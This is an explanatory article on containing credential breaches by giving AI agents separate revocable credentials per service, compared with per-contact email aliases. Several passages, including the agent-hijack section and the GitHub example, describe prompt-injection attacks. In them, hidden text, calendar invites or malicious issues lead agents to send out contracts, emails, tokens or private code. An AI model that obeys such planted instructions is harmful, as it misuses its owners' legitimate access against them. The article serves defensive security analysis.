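# Separate revocable credentials for AI agents: how far revoking one contains a breach

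## Agents, credentials and three kinds of breach

An AI agent is a program driven by a language model that uses tools and outside services to carry out tasks. To read someone's mail or move a meeting, it has to show the service a credential, which is anything the service accepts as proof of permission, such as a password or a secret string. Credentials can leak or be stolen. One proposal for limiting the damage is to give each agent a separate credential for every service it uses and, after a breach, to cancel only the compromised one. Some people already do this with email by giving each contact a different address (an email alias) that forwards to their real mailbox and can be switched off separately. Whether the idea works as well for agents depends on what the attacker obtained, and an attacker can get much more from an agent than from an email address.

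### What an agent does with an account

Unlike a plain chatbot, which returns text for a person to read, an agent produces output that triggers actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. Ordinary software, called the host, gives the language model a list of available tools. The model writes a structured call to one of them, such as a search of the calendar for Thursday afternoon. The host runs the call and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step.

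Several companies now sell agents of this kind to the public. OpenAI launched its version, Dots, in September 2026 and opened it to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, and what each one can do depends on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Its competitors include Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct. Fried (2026) reported at the launch, in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, that each dot has its own cloud computer and can keep working in the background. Muse also runs on a dedicated machine in Meta's cloud (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Both therefore run on somebody else's computer when they use the access a user has granted, often while the user is doing something else.

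Connecting an app such as Gmail means signing in with the provider and approving a list of permissions. For ordinary websites, a ChatGPT dot can now log in with a saved password once the user approves. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. The cookie that keeps it signed in is therefore also a credential the user may need to revoke, though few users would think of it as one.

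The example used from here on is an office assistant that works for one person and holds a separate credential for each of eight services: mail, calendar, documents, chat, code hosting, customer records, payments and cloud hosting (rented computers that run the firm's own software). Access to many of these services is already routine. ChatGPT can read from and write to Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, SharePoint, Box and similar tools, according to OpenAI Academy's guide for school administrators, *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026). Having one credential per service is less common, since some providers let a user approve several related services in a single sign-in. The example assumes full separation because that is the best case for the proposal.

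### One request, from agent to service

Suppose the user tells the assistant to move Thursday's meeting to Friday. The assistant must prove to the calendar service that it is allowed to do this, and the crudest way is to use the user's own password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind many "connect your account" buttons, describes several problems with sharing passwords this way. Every outside program with the password gets far too much access to the account. A break-in at any one of them exposes the password and everything it protects. The owner can shut out one program only by changing the password, which shuts out all the others.

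Under OAuth, the user signs in directly with the provider and approves what the agent may do, so the agent never learns the password. The provider's authorization server then issues an access token, a short-lived string that represents a particular scope and lifetime. The scope is the set of actions and data that the credential permits. For example, it might allow the agent to read and change calendar events but not read mail. When the model writes its call to move the meeting, the host attaches the access token. The calendar service checks that the token is still valid and that its scope covers the change, then moves the meeting without checking whether the user asked for it.

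Access tokens expire, so the authorization server may also issue a longer-lived refresh token to save the user from signing in again each time. The host sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the calendar service. When an access token expires, the host presents the refresh token and receives a new access token with the same or narrower scope. Anyone able to use the refresh token can therefore keep obtaining access after an access token expires.

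The cloud-hosting service in the example takes an API key instead, a long-lived secret string that grants access. An active key is enough to reach Google's services with no further check on who is using it, according to Google's *API Key Management and Security*, and such keys have become a main route to the company's language models. An owner can restrict a key to certain uses, as Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* advises, but it is still a bearer credential, which works for anyone who has a copy.

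Expiry ends a credential's life at a fixed time, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Revocation means telling a service to stop accepting a credential before then, and a person or monitoring program has to notice a reason to do it. For agents, the reasons Surapani and colleagues give include a leaked credential, an abnormal pattern of calls and a detected attack on the agent's instructions, but also ordinary events such as a finished task or a change of model. They rate the revocation of API keys as "manual, irregular" and judge that the revocation of OAuth tokens depends on how each service is set up.

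### The proposal and two tests of containment

Google Cloud already recommends that each team member have a separate key for each application, partly to reduce the harm from a compromised key. The proposal extends this to agents by giving each one its own credential at every service, which no other agent shares and no other service accepts. A firm with three assistants and eight services would issue 24 credentials. If one assistant's credential for customer records leaks, the firm revokes it and leaves the other 23 active. In May 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries made a similar recommendation, that each agent carry its own verified identity and use short-lived credentials, as CyberScoop reported. ChatGPT partly supports this kind of separate revocation. Disconnecting one account stops future access through it, while other connected accounts can stay active, according to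 OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*.

A revocation contains a breach if it passes two tests:

1. The attacker loses all access gained through the breach.
2. Nothing else stops working.

The first test covers more than the revoked credential. If an attacker used a stolen mail token to reset the payments account's password, the breach also gave them access to payments, and revoking the mail token does not end that access. Leaving access in place when it should have ended is under-revocation. It can also result from a misunderstanding. A user might tighten an app's permissions in ChatGPT's settings, but OpenAI warns that this does not revoke access already granted to the account. The user has to disconnect it.

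A revocation that passes the first test stops further access but doesn't undo earlier losses. The test doesn't cover copied data, because revoking a credential can't retrieve mail that an attacker has already downloaded. Even on the user's side, disconnecting an app from ChatGPT leaves earlier conversations, saved files and memories in place.

A revocation fails the second test if it ends access that should have continued, which is called over-revocation. Changing a password that ten programs share is the standard example. Replacing an API key can have the same effect when several applications depend on it, and Google tells users of its Maps services to regenerate keys only as a last resort because of the disruption. Some interruption is unavoidable and does not fail the test. If the assistant's calendar token leaks and the owner revokes it, the assistant cannot use the calendar until it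 has a replacement. The revocation would fail the test if it also made a payment fail or halted a server.

An owner who cancels every credential does well on the first test but badly on the second, while an owner who does nothing gets the opposite result. Separate credentials are attractive because they might let an owner pass both.

### Service-side leak, store theft and agent hijack

In a **service-side leak**, one service, or someone it shared with, exposes the single credential it holds. Suppose the company that hosts the customer records leaves a log file containing the office assistant's token open to the public. Google Cloud notes that API keys are prone to this because they travel with each request and can end up in logs. The attacker can read customer records but can't use the token to access any of the other seven services. Of the three kinds of breach, this one is most like a leaked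 email alias.

In **store theft**, the attacker copies all the credentials that an agent or its host holds. For example, someone might slip malicious code into a software package that the assistant's host installs. The code finds the file of credentials and sends all eight to the attacker, who can then use them from any computer. Issuing the credentials separately didn't prevent the loss, because they were all stored in one file. Such collections tend to build up through convenience. 1Password (2026), which sells a product meant to prevent this, describes people giving an agent a password as a shortcut, after which a copy is saved for next time. The product is a broker, a trusted program that attaches credentials to an agent's requests so that the agent never sees them.

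In an **agent hijack**, the attacker steers an agent that still holds its valid credentials, and does not need to steal any. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker places text where an agent will read it to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. This is possible because tools return emails, web pages and documents to the same model that received the user's request, and all of it is text. For example, a stranger could email the office and include a line in white letters on a white background, telling any assistant that reads the message to find the latest contract and mail it to an outside address. If the assistant that handles the office's mail obeys, it fetches the contract with its valid documents credential and sends it with its valid mail credential.

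Neither service has grounds to reject the request it receives, because both requests come from the right machine and fall within the approved scope. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope for sending email does not specify the intended recipient or the task.

The older computer security term for this is a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. The stranger has no right to see the contract, but the assistant does and uses that right for the stranger. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy, and therefore as a way around authorization, which they think describes it better than calling it a flaw in the model alone. This complicates the proposal, because "revoke the compromised credential" is a clear instruction after a service-side leak but not after a hijack in which no credential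 may have been stolen.

In January 2024, the security firm Zenity demonstrated such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, using malicious calendar invitations to make it forward sensitive emails to outsiders, according to *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026). Zhang and Jiang also tested a safety filter meant to catch hijacked actions before they happen, which combined fixed rules with a language model's judgement. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 27 injection attacks on agents that handle banking, travel, office work and chat. The filter let 95 of 97 legitimate tasks through but stopped only four of the attacks. A general-purpose language model, used as a simple classifier, caught 59.3% of them, which suggests that much of the fault lay in the filter's rules. The filter missed some attacks for a more basic reason: a payment of a plausible amount to a plausible payee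 looks legitimate unless the filter knows whom the user meant to pay. Xcelcor reported that OpenAI says its protections for dots against hidden instructions reduce the risk but don't remove it.

A breach can also change from one kind to another. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor disclosed that an injected prompt could make Slack AI, the assistant inside a workplace chat service, pass tokens from private channels to an attacker. Zhang and Jiang classify this attack as a credential leak, but it begins as a hijack. Once the attacker has the tokens, they can use them without the assistant, so switching the assistant off no longer ends the breach.

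## How one address per contact contains an email leak

Cancelling a leaked email alias usually passes both tests of containment. The reliability depends on the kind of alias and how its owner has used it.

### From sign-up to cancellation

Suppose Anna opens an account with an online shoe shop and doesn't want to share her real email address. With Apple's Hide My Email, she taps the email field on the shop's website and gets an alias, a random address that forwards to her ordinary inbox, according to Apple's *How to use Hide My Email with iCloud+ on your iPhone*. The shop sends its order confirmation to the alias. Apple's relay server forwards the message to Anna's mailbox and deletes its own copy, usually within seconds. If Anna replies, the shop sees the alias as the sender instead of her real address.

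Months later, advertisements for pills start arriving at the alias. Anna gave it only to the shop, so the shop probably either shared it or lost it in a breach. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity reported in 2022 that its readers had often sent in warnings based on this kind of evidence. The readers were usually right, even when the company didn't yet know it had been hacked.

Anna now deactivates the alias. Any further mail to it goes back to the sender, according to Apple's *Stop using, reactivate, or delete a Hide My Email address on iCloud.com*, so the spammers can no longer reach her through it. Her bank and her friends write to other addresses, so their mail still arrives. The shop also can't reach her until she gives it a new address, but the second test allows this unavoidable interruption.

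Unique addresses can also expose a company that plays down a breach. In 2021 the Dutch electronics shop Allekabels announced that a former employee had stolen the data of 5,000 customers, and it notified them. Meanwhile, a hacker was selling what appeared to be the shop's database of 3.6 million customers. The news outlet RTL Nieuws obtained a copy and found that about 5,000 of those customers had signed up with an alias. Its reporters phoned more than thirty people from the database, and those with a unique address had all received the warning. RTL concluded that Allekabels had told only the customers most likely to discover the breach themselves, as KrebsOnSecurity recounted.

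### Plus tags, catch-all addresses and temporary inboxes

A forwarding alias like Anna's has nothing in common with the address behind it. Three other arrangements look similar but are weaker.

The most familiar way to give each contact a separate address is plus-addressing, in which the owner adds a tag to an existing address. *Sieve Email Filtering* (Murchison, 2008), an internet standard for sorting mail, divides the part before the @ sign into a user, a separator and a detail. In ken+sieve@example.org, "ken" is the user and "sieve" the detail, and the message goes to Ken's mailbox. A spammer who deletes "+sieve" gets ken@example.org, which normally works just as well. Blocking the tagged address then doesn't stop the spam, and Ken can't tell who leaked his address, because the tag was his only evidence.

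Ioannidis (2003) foresaw this weakness in *Fighting Spam by Encapsulating Policy in Email Addresses*, predicting that the next generation of spam software would remove whatever followed the plus sign. In 2022, Alex Holden of Hold Security told KrebsOnSecurity that some criminal groups had rules for removing these tags, partly because they expect people who use aliases to report spam. About 0.03% of breached records in circulation contain an alias, and removing tags would lower that share.

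Advertisers also strip tags. UID2, an advertising identifier, recognizes the same person across websites by their email address. UID2's *Normalization and Encoding* instructs companies to remove the plus sign and everything after it from gmail.com addresses, but not from addresses at other domains. The system therefore treats a Gmail user with thirty tagged addresses as one person, even without a breach.

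To keep spammers from getting through by stripping the tag, Ioannidis suggested keeping a second address only for tagged mail and rejecting anything that arrives there without a tag. A spammer could still try a different tag, so the tags also have to be hard to guess.

A catch-all address requires owning a domain. The owner sets the domain to accept mail for any name before the @ sign, and can then invent addresses without registering them. But blocking one name doesn't stop a spammer from making up another at the same domain. If only one person uses the domain, it also links all their addresses, as Privacy Guides' *Email Aliasing* points out.

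Temporary inboxes are the riskiest of the three for anything important. *Characterizing Pixel Tracking through the Lens of Disposable Email Services* (Hu, Peng and Wang, 2019) found that most of these services let anyone read any inbox by entering its address. Over three months, the researchers collected 2.3 million emails from seven services, including 14,715 password-reset messages. A stranger who knows the address can request a reset for an account registered with it, open the public inbox and take over the account. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not log in to any accounts, so they showed that takeovers were possible but did not measure how often they happen. Some services also kept mail far longer than promised, including one that advertised deletion after 25 minutes but held messages for 30 days.

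### Restricting a leaked address in stages

An alias can be partly restricted instead of cancelled. *Adaptive Semi-Private Email Aliases* (Ng, Crowell and Prakash, 2012) describes SEAL, a system the researchers built in which aliases have two settings between fully open and switched off. A SEAL alias consists of a name and eight random characters, as in bob.89dtzx3r. Each character is one of 32, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible endings. Spammers are therefore unlikely to guess a working alias, so when spam arrives, it is safer to conclude that the alias was leaked.

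Whether SEAL delivers a message depends on the state of the alias and on the sender:

| State of the alias | Trusted sender | Unknown sender | Distrusted sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |
| Partly restricted | Delivered | Blocked unless the sender solves a puzzle and the owner approves | Blocked |
| Fully restricted | Delivered | Blocked | Blocked |
| Disabled | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

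An alias starts out unrestricted. When its owner, Bob, notices spam and reports a leak, SEAL marks everyone who has already written to the alias as trusted and moves the alias to the partly restricted state. It also creates a replacement for Bob to give to new contacts. Unknown senders to the old alias receive a CAPTCHA, a puzzle intended to filter out automated mail, and SEAL prompts Bob to decide about a sender only after the sender solves it. Once Bob expects no more new contacts on the old alias, he can restrict it fully. A leaked alias never becomes unrestricted again, but Bob can change his decision about a sender at any time.

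Ng and colleagues expected owners to disable an alias only rarely. Disabling one cuts off legitimate contacts as well as spammers, and the owner then has to give each legitimate contact a new address. This hardly matters for Anna's shoe-shop alias, because she has only one contact to update. Staged restriction is more useful for an alias that all the members of a sports club have in their address books.

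It is also less certain to work. Any spammer who wrote before Bob reported the leak is trusted until Bob corrects the list. The researchers accepted this because the alternative, trusting only those who wrote before the first spam message, could block legitimate senders if Bob got the date wrong. SEAL can also block legitimate mail. If a newsletter moves to a new domain, SEAL treats it as unknown, the newsletter's software ignores the puzzle, and Bob stops receiving it without being told. Senders can also forge the address that a message appears to come from, so a spammer who learns whom Bob trusts could get past either kind of restriction. Disabling the alias is the only setting that works regardless of the address the sender uses.

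### Who passed the addresses on

To see where leaks come from, Ng and colleagues signed up for 56 websites they found by searching for terms such as "fast cash" and "cheap flights". They also signed up for 101 of the most popular sites in 15 categories and for 15 large mailing lists. They used aliases for all the registrations.

After 15 days, 88 of the aliases had received mail. Of these, 62 had received it from only one sender domain. An alias could receive mail from several domains without a leak, since companies own multiple brands and hire outside firms to send their newsletters. The researchers treated two domains as affiliated if they had the same registrant or the website's policies declared the connection. They found such affiliations in the 20 cases they listed with two to six sender domains.

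Four aliases received mail from many more domains than the others did (13, 14, 16 and 128). All four websites stated in their privacy policies that they would share email addresses, so this was disclosed sharing, not theft. The owner can't tell the two apart from the alias alone, but can cancel the four addresses either way and leave every other registration alone. With a single address for everything, finding those four websites among the 172 sign-ups would have been very hard.

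The study lasted only fifteen days, so it would have missed an address that a thief sold months later. *No Phishing With the Wrong Bait* (Drury and Meyer, 2020) describes a longer experiment with a similar result. Shue and colleagues monitored addresses registered at various services for five months, and only those given to less popular websites received spam. Neither experiment provides much evidence about large data breaches, which can happen years after a sign-up and at reputable companies too.

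Ng and colleagues also put aliases in public posts. One alias in a classified advertisement received 24 emails. Seven looked like genuine enquiries, six others claimed to come from the site's administrator, and one claimed to come from the FBI. The alias showed where the senders had found it, but there was no single recipient to blame.

To examine staged restriction, the researchers registered an alias with the travel site TripAdvisor and followed it for 40 days. They chose TripAdvisor because it was known to send offers from affiliated domains, which could stand in for spammers who had obtained a leaked address. All the mail from TripAdvisor's own domain came from two sender addresses. Both addresses had been used within six days, and from then on Bob could have restricted the alias, marked the affiliates as distrusted and still received everything from TripAdvisor itself. If he had done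 so earlier, SEAL might have blocked one of TripAdvisor's own addresses as an unknown sender. The researchers acknowledged that one website is not a rigorous test. It was also an easy test, because the affiliates had no reason to disguise their identities.

People seemed willing to accept the extra work. In a university course whose discussion forum required a university address, 55 of 68 people chose to use SEAL aliases and kept using them all semester.

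### Why individual cancellation needs a list

SEAL's server has to keep a record of every alias and its current state. Ioannidis had tried to avoid such lists because they grow without limit. His scheme stores the rules in the address itself. In the basic version, software encrypts an expiry date and the permitted sender's domain with a key that only the owner has, then adds the result to the owner's address as a long string of letters and digits. When mail arrives, the owner's software uses the key to decrypt the string, checks the date and the sender, and delivers or discards the message without needing a list.

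Ng and colleagues objected that the owner can't change an address's rules after giving it out. If the address leaks, the owner can either live with the spam until the expiry date (under-revocation) or switch to a new key, which invalidates every other address made with the old one (over-revocation). The owner also has to replace every address if someone steals the key from the server.

The criticism is somewhat too harsh. An address that accepts mail only from the shoe shop's domain is of little use to a spammer who doesn't know which sender to imitate, and the encryption hides this. Ioannidis also foresaw leaks and proposed changing the key periodically while keeping a few old ones, so that the software could still recognize mail sent to an older address and ask the sender to confirm that they were legitimate. This makes changing the key less disruptive, but the owner still can't cancel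 one leaked address without affecting the rest. For that, the server needs to store something about the leaked address and check it whenever a message arrives.

### What cancelling an alias leaves exposed

After Anna cancels her alias, the shoe shop still holds her name, delivery address and order history, and so does anyone who copied its database. Cancelling the alias also doesn't undo the harm from a fraudulent message that she answered last week.

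Until she cancels the alias, the leak can make fraud more convincing. Drury and Meyer recommend separate addresses as a way to spot phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money), because a message from "your bank" that arrives at the shoe shop's alias is obviously fake. But someone who stole the alias from the shop can pose as the shop and write to her at the address she gave it. Drury and Meyer warn that people who rely too heavily on the system could become easier to fool after a leak.

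Users can also reveal their real address through ordinary use. The classified-advertising site Craigslist gave each advertiser an anonymous address, and spammers exploited this with fake advertisements. Anyone who replied from their normal mailbox revealed their own address to the spammer. The free plan of the alias service Addy.io doesn't include replies, according to Privacy Guides, so a user who answers a forwarded message from their mailbox also reveals their real address. In group conversations, a recipient who forwards a message or copies in other people may share the alias with them, so its owner can no longer assume that only one contact has it.

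An aliasing service normally handles messages unencrypted, so its users have to trust it as well as their email provider. Some services encrypt incoming mail before forwarding it, which hides the contents from the email provider but not from the aliasing service. The service also knows who is behind each alias. 404 Media's *Apple Gives FBI a User’s Real Name Hidden Behind ’Hide My Email’* describes a 2026 case in which the FBI was investigating a threatening email from a Hide My Email address. Apple gave the FBI the name on the account and records showing that the account had generated 134 such addresses. That investigation was lawful, but an intruder with the same access could also link aliases to their owners.

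Ng and colleagues tried to limit this risk by storing contacts' addresses in scrambled form. A thief who copied SEAL's database would get the users' real mailbox addresses but could not easily recover their contacts' addresses. An attacker who took control of the server could read the mail passing through it until someone noticed. Breaking into Anna's main mailbox would be worse, since it would expose all her aliases and the messages sent to them. Cancelling one alias would not help in either case.

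Finally, cancelling an alias can lock its owner out of an account. Many websites send password resets to the registered address, and Anna may need to remember which alias she used to request a reset. She can reactivate a deactivated alias to receive the message, but Apple can't restore a deleted one, so she may lose the account. She should give the shop a replacement address before she deletes the old one.

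### Five conditions for containment

The successes and failures above suggest five conditions that make cancelling an address work. These conditions are inferred from the evidence; neither Ng and colleagues nor Drury and Meyer listed them.

1. Only one contact holds each address. This is what allows the owner to identify the leaker and to cancel the address without cutting off anyone else. The sports club's shared alias fails this condition, which is why SEAL's intermediate settings are useful there.

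2. The address permits only delivery. A spammer with Anna's alias can send her messages but can't read her mail, whereas a public temporary inbox gives every holder of the address both abilities. An agent's mail credential typically permits reading as well.

3. Nobody can use the address to obtain others. A random forwarding alias reveals nothing about the mailbox behind it or about Anna's other aliases. A plus tag gives away the main address, and the spammer can carry on there after the owner blocks the tag.

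4. The owner controls the point of cut-off. All mail to the alias has to pass through a server that follows the owner's instructions, so cancellation doesn't require the cooperation of the shop or the spammer. The server must also be able to refuse one address at a time, which Ioannidis's scheme could not do.

5. The harm comes from future messages, not past ones. Spam is a nuisance only as long as it keeps arriving, so a late cancellation still prevents most of it. If the damage lies in what someone has already copied, or in a fraud that has already succeeded, cancelling the address comes too late.

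## Issuing a separate credential for each agent and service

A service has to issue each credential, so an agent's owner can't create one whenever they like, as Anna can with an alias. How separate an agent's credentials are therefore depends on each service's issuing procedure as well as on the owner's intentions.

### From the first request to an access token

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic published in November 2024 that lets any agent call any service's tools with the same kinds of message. The agent's host connects to an MCP server run by the service. The first version of MCP did not require remote servers to check who was connecting. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the current version dated July 28, 2026, sets out a full procedure for this based on OAuth.

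When the office assistant first connects to the calendar, its host sends a request without a token. The calendar's server rejects the request, and its reply includes the information the host needs to find the authorization server. The reply should also list the scopes to request.

The host then has to identify itself to the authorization server, which needs a name to show the user and a return address for its answer. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) allows three methods. If the host and server already have a relationship, someone can register the product in advance and give the host an ID. Otherwise, the product's maker can publish a short description at a web address, and the address serves as the ID. The third method, in which the host registers itself automatically, remains only for compatibility with older servers.

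Next, the user signs in and approves the request on a page that shows the product's name. The authorization server sends a one-time code to the return address, and the host exchanges it for an access token and sometimes a refresh token. The host must send the code with a secret it created at the start, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.

The registration method affects which agents a service can tell apart. With automatic registration, the same app on a Windows computer and a Mac counts as two clients. An administrator may find hundreds or thousands of records for one app, according to the Model Context Protocol project's blog. Published descriptions avoid this by giving every copy of a product the same ID. But if the firm's three assistants all run on that product, the calendar may list them as a single app, and the owner may be unable to disconnect just one. Registering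 each assistant in advance under its own ID would keep them separate, provided the product accepts an ID registered this way.

The name on the consent page is also only as reliable as the registration behind it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested 119 servers in detail and found registration flaws in 96.6% of them. They tested only servers that allow automatic registration, so the percentage does not apply to MCP servers in general. Some authorization servers let anonymous applicants register any return address. An attacker could register a program under a familiar name and lure a user to the genuine consent page. If the user approved, the authorization code would go to the attacker, who would then have a separate credential that is not on the firm's list of 24.

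### Binding each token to one service

A token's scope usually doesn't specify where the token works. If it works at several services, any one of them can use it to access the others. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707), by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, adds a way to restrict where a token works. When the host requests a token, it specifies the service where it intends to use the token. The authorization server marks the token for that service, and other services should reject it.

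A single token for several services can also grant more than the agent needs. Suppose the assistant needs to read documents and write to the calendar, so it requests one token that names both services and has the scopes "read" and "write". Under the standard, this is a request for both scopes at both services, which is four permissions when the assistant needed two. The authorization server should remove the excess where it can.

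MCP requires this binding. The host must name the service in its requests, and the service must reject tokens that weren't issued for it. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says the protection also depends on the authorization server supporting it. Some authorization servers may ignore the named service and issue an unrestricted token, according to the IETF's draft standard *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025). RFC 8707 gives the host no way to check which service the authorization server accepted. An owner with 24 separate credentials might therefore not know that some of them work with more than one service.

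A shared refresh token can also undo the separation. In an example from Campbell and colleagues, a user approves access to a calendar and a contacts service together. The host receives a one-hour access token for the calendar, then uses the accompanying refresh token to obtain another for the contacts. The two access tokens are separate, but anyone with the refresh token can obtain both. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues warn in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* that this makes refresh tokens attractive to attackers. For the proposal to work, the user has to approve each service separately, so that each has its own refresh token.

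MCP recommends short-lived access tokens. For software that can't reliably keep a secret, such as an app on a user's computer, it also requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token each time the host uses it. Forgotten credentials stay dangerous for widely varying periods. At GitHub, the tokens an installed app uses expire after an hour, while refresh tokens last six months.

A connection may also involve a credential that the agent never holds. Zhou and colleagues found that 81 of the 119 servers connected to another service on the user's behalf. For example, an MCP server for the note-taking service Notion accepts one token from the agent and uses a second to reach Notion itself. MCP forbids the server from passing on the first token, which keeps the two separate, but revoking the agent's token does not necessarily end the server's access to Notion. If the leak came from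 the server, the owner may have to revoke the second token at Notion as well.

### Which credentials services accept

MCP makes authorization optional, and its OAuth procedure doesn't apply to servers that run on the user's own computer. Those servers take credentials from their environment, usually from settings that the host passes to them at start-up. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that many tools still ask for API keys because the services behind them don't support OAuth.

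The main types of credential differ in how well they suit separate revocation:

| Credential | What it represents | What it reaches | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Often an account, with no particular user | Usually a whole account or service | Often not until someone revokes it |
| Personal access token | The user who created it | Up to everything that user can reach | Often after months, or never |
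| OAuth access token | A user's approval of one client | The approved scopes, at one service if bound to it | Usually within minutes or hours |
| OAuth refresh token | The same approval | Everything the user approved | Often after months |
| Workload identity | A program running in a known environment | Whatever the service allows that program | Soon, with automatic renewal |

Workload identity, common in cloud hosting, is easy to renew and replace, but it identifies only the program. Surapani and colleagues point out that the service still needs to know which user the program is acting for.

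Skverer (2025) surveyed 5,205 open-source MCP projects in *State of MCP Server Security 2025* and found that 88% of the servers required credentials, 53% used static credentials (API keys or personal access tokens), and only 8.5% used OAuth. Of the servers that took API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, the start-up settings described above.

These figures are rough. Skverer, who works for a security firm that sells credential management, had a language model read each project's README file, the introduction written for users, but not its code. The model couldn't identify the credential type for 26.4% of the servers, and OAuth's share of the rest was about 14%. The sample also favoured popular projects.

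Two studies of servers running on the internet suggest that an owner can't assume a server supports separate OAuth tokens. Of the 7,973 servers that Zhou and colleagues found, 30.45% used OAuth, 29% used static tokens or keys, and 40.55% exposed their tools without any authentication. In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found no OAuth on 91.8% of the 414 servers tested, though some of those may have used keys instead. The two studies found their servers in different ways, and the population changes quickly. Three days after one of Padilla's scans, 41.6% of the servers in it had disappeared. Neither sample represents the large commercial services that an office assistant mostly uses.

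Many of the open servers were only demonstrations, but Zhou and colleagues found one that exposed more than 5,000 internal customer records to anyone who connected. Its owner had no credential to revoke and could stop the exposure only by adding authentication or taking the server offline.

### Three assistants and eight services

Even where services support it, a firm has to decide how finely to divide its credentials. With three assistants that each use eight services, there are 24 connections to protect:

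| Unit of issue | Credentials needed | Effect of revoking one | Connections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per agent | 3 | One assistant loses all eight services | 8 |
| One per service | 8 | All three assistants lose one service | 3 |
| One per agent and service | 24 | One assistant loses one service | 1 |
| One per task and service | New ones for each task | One task loses one service | Part of 1 |

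Suppose the company that hosts the customer records leaks the office assistant's credential. If the firm issued one credential per agent, the attacker can also enter the other seven services, and revoking the credential cuts the assistant off from all eight. If it issued one per service, the attacker can reach only the customer records, but revoking the credential also stops the other two assistants from using them. If it issued 24 credentials, one for each assistant on each service, the attacker can still reach only the customer records, and the other two assistants keep working after the leaked credential is revoked.

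The advantage over one credential per service disappears if the leaked log contains requests from all three assistants. The firm then has to revoke three credentials, and every assistant loses access to the customer records, just as if they had shared a key. However, separate credentials never cause more disruption than the broader kinds, because the firm can still revoke them in groups, and it can't divide a shared credential after a leak. It can revoke one assistant's eight credentials or one service's three, provided it has recorded which assistant and service each one is for.

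*AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026) goes further and proposes issuing tokens for each task. They last five minutes by default and cover only what the task requires. The agent can renew a token a limited number of times but can't widen its scope. An operator can revoke a single token, or all those belonging to an agent, a task or a chain of delegation.

When an agent uses a 15-minute token for a two-minute task, the token stays valid for 13 minutes after the task ends. Artis calculates that for 100 agents this adds up to 21,666 hours a day, assuming each agent completes 1,000 tasks a day. An agent working without a break could finish only 720, which brings the total down to 15,600 hours.

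Deciding what permissions a task will need is harder. Artis argues that nobody can set an agent's permissions in advance because its behaviour is unpredictable, yet the proposed system issues the token when the agent starts, before anyone knows what steps it will take. If the token is too narrow, the agent has to stop and request another. An agent also has to prove its identity before it can obtain its first credential. Surapani and colleagues recommend a separate identity for this purpose, with no authority to act on its own. The firm has to protect that identity as well, even if every task token expires within minutes.

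### Why the scheme suits a service-side leak

A firm can issue a credential that only one assistant uses, and only at one service. If that service leaks the credential, the attacker at first has only the access that revoking it would remove. The credential also points to the source of the leak, much as Anna's alias did.

The evidence is less direct than with email, because spam arrives in Anna's own mailbox, while an attacker uses a stolen token at the service, where the requests look legitimate. The owner may learn of the misuse only if the service keeps a log and someone notices an unfamiliar location or an odd pattern of requests. Even then, the token could have leaked from either the service or the assistant's host, since both had a copy. If only the customer-records token is misused, the service is the more likely source. If tokens for several unrelated services are misused at the same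 time, the host is more likely, and the firm should treat the incident as theft of the host's credential store.

GitHub lets anyone who has the value of certain tokens request their revocation without signing in. A researcher who finds one of these tokens in a public file can have it revoked without first finding out who owns it.

### Separate credentials with too much power

Giving an assistant its own credential doesn't limit what that credential permits. If the firm issues 24 credentials with administrator rights, someone who stole the one for cloud hosting could shut down every server the firm rents there. Revoking that credential would leave the other 23 connections working but wouldn't bring the servers back.

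*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack on an agent connected to GitHub. An attacker posted a malicious issue (a public comment reporting a problem) in a public repository. The agent read the issue, followed its instructions, copied material from private repositories and published it. The agent's token gave access to every repository its user could reach. Restricting the token to the public repository would have prevented the theft, but only giving the agent its own token would not have.

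Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend restricting each token to one service and to the data and actions the client needs. In practice, permissions tend to grow. If an MCP server doesn't specify which scopes (permissions) a request needs, the host requests all those on the server's published list, which is supposed to be short. If the assistant later needs another scope, the host should request it along with all the scopes it requested before, so that existing functions keep working. An assistant that once needed permission to delete a file may therefore still have it months later.

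An agent's powers can also grow even if no individual credential changes. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments. They recommend a new review whenever someone adds a tool, because added tools can create combinations that nobody approved as a whole.

### Revoking one type of token at a time

GitHub's emergency controls became more selective during 2026. In February, GitHub (2026) let the owners of company accounts revoke or delete credentials for all their users at once. It advised doing this only in major incidents, because it could break automated processes and disrupt developers' work. In June, GitHub added an option to revoke all of a single user's credentials. Since August, administrators have also been able to revoke just one type of credential, for one user or the whole organization, according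 to GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type*.

Suppose an employee has a personal access token for each of the three assistants and two SSH keys, which let their computers connect to GitHub. One of the tokens leaks. The June control would remove all five credentials. The August control can remove the three tokens and keep the SSH keys, but two assistants still lose access unnecessarily. Revoking only the leaked token would avoid this. The August control is therefore more useful when an administrator knows what type of credential leaked but not which one.

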